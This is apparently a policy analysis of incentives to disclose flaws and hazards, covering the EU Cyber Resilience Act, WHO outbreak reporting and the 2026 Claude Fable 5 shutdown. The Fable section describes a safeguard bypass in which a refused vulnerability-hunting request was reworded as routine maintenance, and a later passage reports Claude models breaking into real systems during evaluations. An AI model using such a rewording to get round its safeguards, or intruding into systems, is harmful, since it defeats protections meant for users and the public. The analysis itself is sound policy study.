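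The Huawei case gives vendors a reason to ask, before they open their code, for the same inspection of their competitors and a clear account of what a good result would earn. A government would find the second hard to promise if its main worry is the vendor's home country, because inspecting today's code cannot show what a future update will contain or what another government might order the vendor to do.

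### Europe's 24-hour rule

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also requires companies to tell governments about exploited flaws, even if no patch exists yet. The duty took effect on 11 September 2026, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the reporting website the same day (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). It covers manufacturers of almost any product with software sold in the EU. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines.

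The first draft alarmed security experts. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), they warned that dozens of agencies would share a live database of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse and hackers could steal. They also feared that manufacturers would become less willing to hear from researchers if each report triggered many official notices.

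Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline but addressed some of these objections. The rule applies only when a malicious actor is exploiting the flaw, so a researcher's private report does not trigger the deadline, although it can in China. By then some attackers already know about the flaw, so a government gains less of an advantage from hearing about it. A manufacturer reports to ENISA and one EU country's response team at the same time, and that team forwards the notice to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is sold.

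The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) defines when the first team can hold back a notice from other countries. It may wait, for example, if the manufacturer expects a fix within 72 hours, if the notice contains enough detail for an unskilled attacker to exploit the flaw, or if another country's team can't keep the information safe. One of the experts' main requests was to prohibit intelligence agencies from using the reports, but the articles that create the duty do not include this ban.

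The Act only partly protects a manufacturer that files a report. The manufacturer does not take on extra liability through "the mere act of notification", but the response teams must give market surveillance authorities, which can order a product off the market, the information they need for enforcement. A report could therefore lead indirectly to lost sales. Most of the Act's security requirements apply only from December 2027, so it is too early to know whether this risk will make manufacturers slower to notice attacks on their products. The website can't yet accept voluntary reports of flaws or near misses, but ENISA plans to add this later.

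### A weakness in the mathematics

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about flaws that no single maker can patch. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

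Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. Withholding details of the newer weaknesses is consistent with coordinated disclosure, since those details could help attackers while users are still switching to other algorithms.

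It was sensible to report the discovery to the US government first, because it sets many of the standards concerned and can push thousands of organisations to change their systems at once. But it also includes the NSA, whose job is to break foreign codes as well as to protect American ones. There is no public evidence that the NSA has exploited the weaknesses, and on 2 December it urged a faster move to the new standards, which would make the weaknesses less useful. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid. Other outsiders can't check this. They also can't check the companies' claim that they reported "promptly", because the exact dates of discovery are secret.

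Unlike in China, no known law forced the companies to go to the government first, but they were still under pressure. Anthropic had lost its market for nearly three weeks in June under the Fable 5 order, so it had good reason to keep officials on its side. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, described such cooperation as essential to America's "commercial leadership" as well as its security.

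Secrecy caused problems even in the first week. Caputo and colleagues recount that Anthropic announced a separate, theoretical attack on the quantum-resistant standards on the Monday. Two days later the NSA called for urgent upgrades, while officials denied any "immediate and widespread threat" in a second statement. Cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. Bitcoin plunged and security companies' shares soared, so anyone who knew the details in advance could have made a lot of money.

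The NSA is reportedly considering restrictions on cryptography research that uses AI. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) argues that restrictions would leave Americans more exposed, because researchers would find fewer weaknesses before attackers did. Anthropic and OpenAI warn that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both companies have a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions, but the Wassenaar controls did hinder defenders in much the way they describe. They are also strengthening safeguards so that their models won't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Independent cryptographers who want to check the December findings may therefore be unable to use the models best suited to the work.

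## Do countries hide disease outbreaks to avoid trade bans?

A government has more reason to hide a dangerous disease outbreak in its own territory than a software flaw, which is usually in somebody else's product. If it reports the outbreak, it may get vaccines and expert help, but other countries may also stop buying its food and cancel flights. Governments have been sending reports to the World Health Organization (WHO) for decades, so researchers can measure how they respond to the threat of these losses.

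### What reporting cost Peru, India and South Africa

Peru announced a cholera epidemic in January 1991, and its South American neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food. According to *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007), Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health care and lost work.

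India's losses were larger, and the evidence of disease was weaker. In September 1994 a hospital in the city of Surat admitted seven patients with pneumonia-like symptoms, and two died within a day. Officials suspected plague and declared an outbreak at once rather than wait a week for laboratory confirmation. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* (Cash and Narasimhan, 2000) reports that Bangladesh, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates then stopped importing Indian food, and Italy blocked all Indian goods, although the WHO had asked countries not to restrict trade or travel. Most estimates put India's losses at over $2 billion. An Indian institute later reported that no case met the WHO's laboratory standard for plague. Peru and Vietnam had reported more confirmed cases in 1993 and 1994, but no country restricted trade with them as a result.

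South Africa had much better evidence when it told the WHO about a new variant of the Covid-19 virus on 24 November 2021. Its scientists had found the variant, soon named Omicron, by sequencing the virus's genes. The next day Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five nearby countries, and the European Union and the United States soon imposed restrictions too. South Africa's foreign ministry called this "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Dutch scientists then found Omicron in a sample taken on 19 November, so the variant had been in the Netherlands, unnoticed, at least five days before South Africa reported it. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December because the variant was already spreading at home.

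### Measuring the silence

All three governments reported their outbreaks, so these cases don't show whether others stayed silent. Reports may also be late because many poor countries lack the laboratories and trained staff to recognise an outbreak quickly. In *Concealing Disease*, Worsnop (2019) used data on how promptly countries reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. She found evidence that governments also delay reporting outbreaks they know about because they don't want to report them. Better laboratories alone may therefore not bring faster reports. However, such data can show only delays, because an outbreak that a government successfully hid would never enter the dataset.

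In a 2015 survey of the national offices that report to the WHO, 40% were concerned that announcing a possible international emergency could damage their country's public image, according to PreventionWeb's *Preparedness efforts for health threats*. Epidemiologists interviewed for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, published in 2026, named political and economic obstacles to reporting, as well as shortages of staff and diagnostic equipment.

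The effect of a change in incentives is easiest to see in African reports of meningitis. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated and paid special attention to travellers from countries where the disease was common. The vaccine cost $55, more than many pilgrims could afford, so a government that reported cases risked making the pilgrimage harder for its citizens. The incentive reversed in 1996, when the WHO and its partners began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic.

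*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) compared 54 African countries before and after both changes. Under the Saudi rules, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by about five percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. Once countries received vaccine for reporting outbreaks, the yearly change in that share was about six points higher than the earlier trend. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no similar pattern.

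Reports fell much less in the countries with the most meningitis. If the Saudi rules had led to more vaccination and less disease, reports should have fallen sharply there too. Laxminarayan and colleagues suggest that a country with a long history of epidemics could not credibly claim to have none, whereas one with a few cases a year could.

The evidence that rewards increase reporting is stronger than the evidence that penalties reduce it. When the researchers used measles as a control, the estimated fall in reporting under the Saudi rules shrank to 3.4 points and was only weakly significant, while the rise after 1996 remained. But the WHO standardised meningitis reporting when the vaccine scheme began, which could explain part of the rise. A vaccination rule for pilgrims is also much milder than a ban on a country's food exports, so the study does not show how many reports a trade ban would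 suppress.

### Why a sanction can stop a country from looking

Malani and Laxminarayan's *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2011) models a country's decision to report an outbreak as a game. The country privately learns from imperfect tests that it may have an outbreak. If it reports, the WHO sends medical help, which makes a full epidemic less likely, but trading partners also impose sanctions to protect themselves. The WHO and the trading partners can't coordinate, so the WHO can't promise a country that its report will bring help without sanctions.

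In the simplest version, where a positive test is always right, the country reports if

S − R ≤ [p(0) − p(c)] × y

Here S is the country's loss from sanctions after it reports an outbreak, and R is its loss from restrictions that partners impose even without a report. The probability that the outbreak becomes an epidemic is p(0) without medical help and p(c) with it, and y is the loss an epidemic would cause inside the country. The right-hand side is therefore the value of the medical help.

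Suppose an epidemic would cost a country 1,000, and reporting an outbreak would bring help that cuts the chance of an epidemic from 50% to 20%. The help is worth 300. If reporting would also bring sanctions that cost 400, and staying silent would cost nothing, the country hides the outbreak.

A sanction too small to stop a country from reporting outbreaks can still discourage it from looking for them. If sanctions cost 100, finding and reporting an outbreak leaves the country 200 better off. If they cost 250, it still reports, but it gains only 50. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an outbreak, and better laboratories would raise the chance of detecting it from 50% to 70%. The laboratories are worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 200 = 4 to the country under the milder sanction and 1 under the harsher one. A country facing the harsher sanction may therefore report everything it finds but spend very little on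 looking, much like the companies that choose not to test their products. In this model, a country can't control an outbreak without outside help, so it gains nothing from detecting one unless it reports it. Real governments can often treat patients themselves, which gives them some reason to look whatever the sanctions.

Restrictions imposed without a report have the opposite effect, because the country loses trade even if it stays silent. If it has already lost 150 because trading partners are nervous, a sanction of 400 for reporting adds only 250 to its losses, and the country reports. Such restrictions are common. Poultry sales in Bulgaria fell by 60% in 2006 before anyone had found bird flu there.

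The model also shows that better tests can discourage reporting, though Malani and Laxminarayan stress that they need not. A more reliable test makes a positive result more alarming, so trading partners respond more harshly. It also makes silence more reassuring, so they relax when they hear nothing. Both changes make silence more attractive relative to reporting. Rumours and news stories are less likely to discourage reporting because they can expose a country that stays silent.

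Some sanctions may still be justified, because closing a border can slow a disease. In the 2007 version of the model, partners who ignore the cost of sanctions to the reporting country save some lives once an outbreak has been reported. But the prospect of those sanctions may keep the country from reporting the outbreak at all.

### Rules against overreaction

Since the nineteenth century, international health agreements have rested on a bargain in which countries announce their outbreaks and others limit the harm they do to trade in response, as *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* explains. The current agreement is the International Health Regulations, which governments rewrote in 2005. The WHO can recommend that countries keep their borders open, but it can't punish those that don't.

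Many countries don't hide outbreaks. According to the abstract of *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017), close to a quarter of countries imposed trade or travel barriers against the WHO's advice during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and again during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Worsnop argues that the WHO may have made matters worse by declaring an international emergency, which alarms governments without increasing the consequences of ignoring its advice. Because no country can credibly promise not to overreact, others have reason to conceal outbreaks.

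The 2005 rules also made concealment harder. Under the old rules, the WHO could not alert other countries to an outbreak until the affected government confirmed it. In November 2002, a Canadian system that scans online news picked up signs of an unusual illness in southern China. The WHO asked the Chinese government, which rebuffed the inquiry. The WHO did not issue its first global alert until 12 March 2003, and the disease, SARS, eventually killed more than 800 people. The new rules let the WHO share information from unofficial sources when the risk is serious enough and the government will not cooperate.

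Ge (2025), in *Empowered by Information*, tested whether this made governments more forthcoming, using the number of outbreak reports on the WHO's website for each of 151 countries from 1996 to 2019. She expected the largest change in countries that were politically distant from the United States, based on their UN votes. These countries could expect harsher border restrictions and less help, so they had more reason to hide an outbreak while hiding was still possible.

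Reporting by these countries rose relative to the others after the reform. For each extra point of distance on the voting scale, annual reports (with one added to every count, because most were zero) rose by 8% to 38% more. The range is wide because it covers different ways of allowing for each country's existing trend, so the direction is more certain than the size. Some of the increase might come from the WHO publishing without permission, but the result held when Ge removed reports that showed no sign of government cooperation. Distance from China or Russia made no similar difference.

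The threat gets countries to report because they will face other countries' restrictions either way, but it does not make reporting less harmful to them. In Ge's model, the isolated countries face strong restrictions and get little help. How well the threat works also depends on how the richest countries react to WHO information, and the United States left the WHO in January 2026.

In *Scared to Share*, Carnegie and Carson (2023) propose letting governments report some information in confidence. Cash and Narasimhan proposed compensating poor countries for the losses that a report causes. Countries would lose less by reporting under either proposal, but an outbreak can stay confidential only until other countries need to protect themselves from it.

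### Closing a district instead of a country

Animal trade has a more developed way to limit the penalty. Under World Trade Organization rules, an importing country must take account of which parts of an exporting country are free of a disease. The exporting country draws a zone around the infected farm, kills the exposed animals, stops other animals from leaving and tests the farms nearby. Exports from the rest of the country can then continue.

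Brazil, the world's largest chicken exporter, needed such an arrangement in May 2025, when it confirmed bird flu on a commercial farm for the first time. The farm was in Montenegro, a municipality in the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul. Japan stopped buying chicken meat from that municipality only. China, the European Union and South Korea at first banned chicken from all of Brazil, a country larger than the EU. Brazil found no further cases on commercial farms and declared itself free of the disease on 18 June, after the standard 28 days. China did not lift its ban until November.

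Later that month, Spain found African swine fever in wild boar near Barcelona, its first cases since 1994. China banned pork only from the province of Barcelona, under an agreement made before the outbreak, while Japan and Mexico stopped buying pork from the whole country. An exporter that wants to be sure of a regional limit therefore has to negotiate it in advance, which gives a large buyer such as China some leverage. An exporter can challenge an unjustified ban at the World Trade Organization, but the process is slow. Russia banned pigs and pork from the entire EU in early 2014 over cases in Lithuania, and the final ruling against the ban came three years later.

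In theory, regional limits should improve reporting because they reduce S in the model. They also reward surveillance directly, since an exporter has to test widely to prove that the rest of the country is free of disease. Laxminarayan and Malani (2009), in *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks*, reach a similar conclusion about sanctions that scale with the outbreak's size when a country reports it. These reward early reporting, while the outbreak is small.

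However, no study seems to have compared how quickly countries report animal diseases with and without regional agreements. Brazil and Spain both reported promptly, but Brazil did so knowing that several of its biggest customers would ban chicken from the whole country. Limiting a ban to one region also leaves most of the loss with the farmers there, who are often the first to see sick animals. Unless the government compensates them for the animals it kills, they may have as much reason to hide an outbreak as they would under a nationwide ban.

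### An outbreak gives itself away

A government can rarely hide a serious outbreak for long, because patients fill hospitals, doctors talk and travellers carry the disease abroad. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* links the internet and a free press to faster reporting. Hiding an outbreak usually only delays its discovery, and it risks a larger epidemic and the same sanctions later.

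Disease outbreaks produce patients, but if a developer says nothing about a dangerous capability in an AI model, outsiders may have no sign of it until someone misuses it or another company builds a similar model. The WHO could press China about SARS because it had already heard rumours, but an AI regulator may have no rumours to follow up.

The developer also has less to gain from asking for help. An epidemic kills the reporting country's own people, so its government may accept a trade ban in return for vaccines. If someone misused an AI system, most of the victims would probably be outside the company that made it. In the model, y would be small for the developer, so even a minor loss of sales could keep it quiet.

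## What happened when a reported flaw took Claude Fable 5 off the market?

Peru and India reported their own outbreaks, and foreign governments then stopped buying their goods. In Anthropic's case, another company reported the problem and Anthropic's own government imposed the penalty. In June 2026, Amazon told US officials about a way around some of Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and by the next night Anthropic had switched the model off for every customer worldwide. The people involved have given very different accounts of how dangerous the flaw was and whether Anthropic could have avoided the shutdown.

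### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

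Within two days, Amazon's researchers had found the bypass and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to contact the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Anthropic's models. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day.

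Accounts of the next day don't quite match. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not say what the threat was. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

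The department issued its order in an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company in confidence that it needs an export licence. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreign nationals everywhere. The letter did not explain what military intelligence use the models made possible. Its legal basis was also doubtful. A customer who sends Fable a question gets an answer, not a copy of the model, so it is unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June.

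Officials apparently meant the order to reach American customers too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising he would have to take the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. The same official said that CAISI and the NSA found the company's first changes inadequate, so Anthropic made more. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

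### How serious was the flaw?

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security, read the researchers' report at Anthropic's request. She explains in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems. It cooperated when they reworded the request as routine maintenance, and after several manual steps they had scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic says that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

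Moussouris, who helped negotiate defenders' exemption from the Wassenaar controls, called this ordinary defensive work, because programmers have to find flaws, fix them and check the fix. Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. The letter is therefore better evidence of what other models could do, which the signatories knew from their daily work, than of what Amazon had found.

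In its defence, Anthropic pointed out that its older model Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable. It also explained that it had deliberately set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small failure would not let a dangerous one through. It believed the bypass had got only as far as this safety margin.

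Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in that conclusion, but no one seems to have contradicted its test results. Weaker models could match Fable because the flaws were fairly easy to find, so Amazon's demonstration did not depend on Fable's special abilities. But the comparison doesn't show whether the same rewording would have worked on harder code, where those abilities would matter. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but it doesn't appear to have published a test on harder code.

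The government was more worried about the model behind the safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic had judged that model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so safeguards that were easy to bypass could bring back the original risk. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. This may be why Anthropic failed to persuade the government by arguing that weaker models could do the same things.

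There is little evidence to support the government's account. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He referred questions about the analysis to CAISI. The results of that evaluation do not seem to be public, and officials had only about a day between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the letter.

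Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Nolan (2026) wrote that it was unclear what evidence the officials had, and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with the company.

After the order ended, Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because the old safeguards had prompted the order. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it is hard to reconcile with the US official's account that CAISI had found the first repairs inadequate.

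A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had handled the release with a "lack of seriousness" and that the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the flaw or paused access. David Sacks, a White House adviser who had often attacked Anthropic, said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. Even if Anthropic was right that the flaw was minor, refusing a short pause may have been unwise. But if its account of the call is accurate, the company had 90 minutes to decide whether to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people, without knowing what the threat was.

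### What Amazon and the government wanted

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to Herrera and Nolan. It also sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and was one of the first Glasswing partners. So although Amazon develops competing models, it had a lot to lose from the shutdown, particularly because Anthropic had just filed confidentially to list its shares.

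Amazon's known conduct doesn't look much like an attack on a competitor. It told Anthropic about the bypass promptly, and Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. This account comes from people familiar with Amazon, though. Politico quoted a source as saying that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, but Nolan found it unclear whether such a request prompted the tests. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice and that it doesn't discuss the details. It is also unknown whether Jassy expected an export control, although he almost certainly knew that the administration and Anthropic were on bad terms.

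At least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which did not name them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, mentions reports that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had bypassed the safeguards. The calls gave the government more technical reason to worry only if the callers had found weaknesses independently, and not if they were repeating Amazon's result or wanted a competitor off the market.

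The government's motives are also in dispute. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, cited the administration's hostility to the company when he questioned the Fable 5 order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

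Security officials had a separate grievance about access to Mythos. The Washington Post reported that the administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get access, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If so, Amazon's report gave the government an occasion to do what the NSA already wanted.

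Two weeks later the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation. But OpenAI received a request before releasing its model, while Anthropic received an order three days after releasing Claude Fable 5.

### What the shutdown and the repair cost

The repair made Fable less useful for programming, because the new filter blocks harmless requests more often and passes them to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not say how much more often. Security workers were already joking on launch day about how much Fable refused to do.

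Moussouris had predicted that any attempt at a fix would weaken the model for defenders, and the extra blocked requests support her prediction. She had also written that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed, which seems too pessimistic, at least about the specific technique, because the filter almost always blocks it. Such filters can improve with time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company has since narrowed its biology filter, which had blocked even requests that were almost certainly harmless.

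Only one source, the blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), appears to have measured what competitors gained. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that software developers use to send requests to many companies' models. The table shows some of these companies' shares of the text that users sent.

| Company | 2–8 June (before Fable) | 9–15 June (Fable released, then withdrawn) | 23–29 June (Fable offline) |
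|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% |

Anthropic's traffic also fell by about 5% between the second and last of these weeks, while total traffic on OpenRouter grew. The Chinese company Z.ai gained the most, but it had released a new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June at a tenth of Fable's price. That model would probably have attracted many of these users anyway. Anthropic's share ended only 1.5 percentage points lower than in the week before Fable's release.

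OpenRouter is also a single service, and its users can switch models more easily than a company that has built its work around one supplier. The research firm Forrester judged that Anthropic's direct losses were limited because Fable had been on sale for only three days, too short for businesses to come to depend on it. In July, Bratton wrote in *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that the lead of Anthropic's programming tool was "proving hard to shake". The blog post's figures don't include Amazon's models, so they can't show whether Amazon won any customers.

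### Did the order punish openness?

Ben Murphy, a fellow at the think tank Institute for Progress, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls* (Arel, 2026), a self-described low-confidence post, suggests that Anthropic suffered because it had tried to alert the government to its models' dangers. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it from serving foreigners* (Kahn, 2026) quotes several critics, including the security researcher Peter Girnus, who made a similar point with much less sympathy. He argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a weapon, a government will eventually believe it.

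This argument is convincing for warnings about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had publicised Mythos's hacking skills since April, and officials then treated any model above Mythos's level as a national security matter. Another developer could reasonably conclude that it should say less about what its model can do. Silence is also fairly safe, because outsiders can't easily contradict a company that keeps quiet about an unreleased model.

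The argument is weaker for flaws in safeguards. According to CNAS, Anthropic's own model card for Fable 5 disclosed that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. There is no sign that officials objected to this disclosure. The order followed a different flaw, which Amazon found in no more than two days and reported. Once a model is on sale, outsiders are likely to find a weakness in its safeguards, so a developer gains little by hiding one and a lot by finding it first.

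The main reply to Murphy's warning is that Anthropic regained its market once it dealt with the flaw. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes the jailbreak as "now addressed". The penalty lasted less than three weeks, and if the source close to the government is right, a pause would have prevented it. A developer has less reason to hide a flaw if the worst outcome is a short interruption rather than a permanent ban.

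But to get the order lifted, Anthropic had to do more than repair the flaw. It reportedly also agreed to look for security risks in the models, cooperate with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The other models that could do the same things as Fable stayed on sale. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary licensing system, because the government had no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. This uncertainty may deter developers from reporting flaws more than the 19-day shutdown does, because they can't predict whether a report will lead to a friendly phone call or a worldwide shutdown.

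The case will also influence the next company that finds a flaw in a competitor's model. Makers of ordinary software often get 90 days to prepare a fix before anyone else hears of a flaw. Anthropic had two days at most before Jassy told the White House, and his warning reached the Treasury Secretary more or less by chance. A researcher who only wants the flaw fixed may now prefer to tell only the developer. Someone who wants to damage a competitor may suspect that a phone call to officials is enough, despite what Kessler told Congress.

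CNAS recommends that CAISI and the NSA receive all such reports, reproduce the bypass and try it on other companies' models before the government decides what to do. That process would have answered Anthropic's main objection in June. It would also make a report less useful for harming a competitor, since the test might show that the accuser's own model has the same weakness. Anthropic has invited researchers to submit hacking jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, and is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

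The clearest lesson is for developers, who now have reason to keep the government on their side. One person told Axios that the order had created "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would no longer defy the White House. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had asked developers to share new models with the government voluntarily before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't share them. But early access alone did not protect Anthropic, which had given notice of Fable's release and had help from both UK AISI and the US government in testing its safeguards.

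### What companies have done since June

Within two weeks of the order, OpenAI limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners at the government's request. Lutnick had reportedly warned the company not to go ahead without approval from more agencies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI stationed experts in Washington to answer questions, a source said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At the general release on 9 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports.

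The Fable order can't explain all of this, because OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic's shutdown, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). But the episode suggests that developers are telling the government more. The public may not benefit, because the administration had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations.

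Developers have continued to publish bad news about their own models. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during evaluations (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The models were running without their hacking safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had given them internet access. On 4 August UK AISI reported a similar incident from its own tests of Mythos 5. Three days later OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra might have reached its highest level of hacking capability, the kind of admission the Fable order should have discouraged most. OpenAI's September launch documents for Astra also contained bad news.

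These disclosures count against the prediction that companies would stop disclosing, but companies may still have disclosed less than they otherwise would have. Anthropic also could not be sure of keeping its incidents secret, because they involved other people's computers. OpenAI's August announcement is stronger evidence because probably no outsider knew about the result.

No other case of an AI company reporting a competitor's flaw to the government seems to have become public since June. Companies may be reporting flaws to each other instead, or officials may be keeping the reports confidential. Even in June, the public learned of the calls to officials only because people talked to journalists.

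## How do governments use safety tests of foreign AI models?

The US government's CAISI published six evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026, one of them jointly with UK AISI. American politicians have cited this work when arguing for restrictions on Chinese models, which compete with American ones. The US government's evaluation of Fable 5, by contrast, does not seem to be public.

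### A tester inside the trade department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST (2025) announced the new name in June and described the centre as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI. Shortly before, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that companies wanted somewhere to have a model checked, but "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

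NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the current duties of the centre, which took that name in 2026. They include evaluating the systems of "adversaries" and looking for backdoors in them. The centre must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It therefore looks for faults in foreign models while opposing some of the foreign rules that could require tests of American ones.

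Other parts of the Commerce Department run export controls and help American companies sell abroad. In January 2025 the department put Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, on its Entity List. So the same department tests Z.ai's models, limits what Americans can sell to it, and promotes its American competitors' exports. These roles give the department a reason to prefer some results to others and to choose which ones the public sees, though they don't show that CAISI's scientists distort their results.

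CAISI also has a small budget, about $15 million this year, while UK AISI has almost six times as much, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to another department, because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety.

### Six tests of Chinese models

The first report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The American models did better on nearly all 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. When testers used public jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models gave harmful answers in 95 to 100% of tests and the American ones in 5 to 12%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

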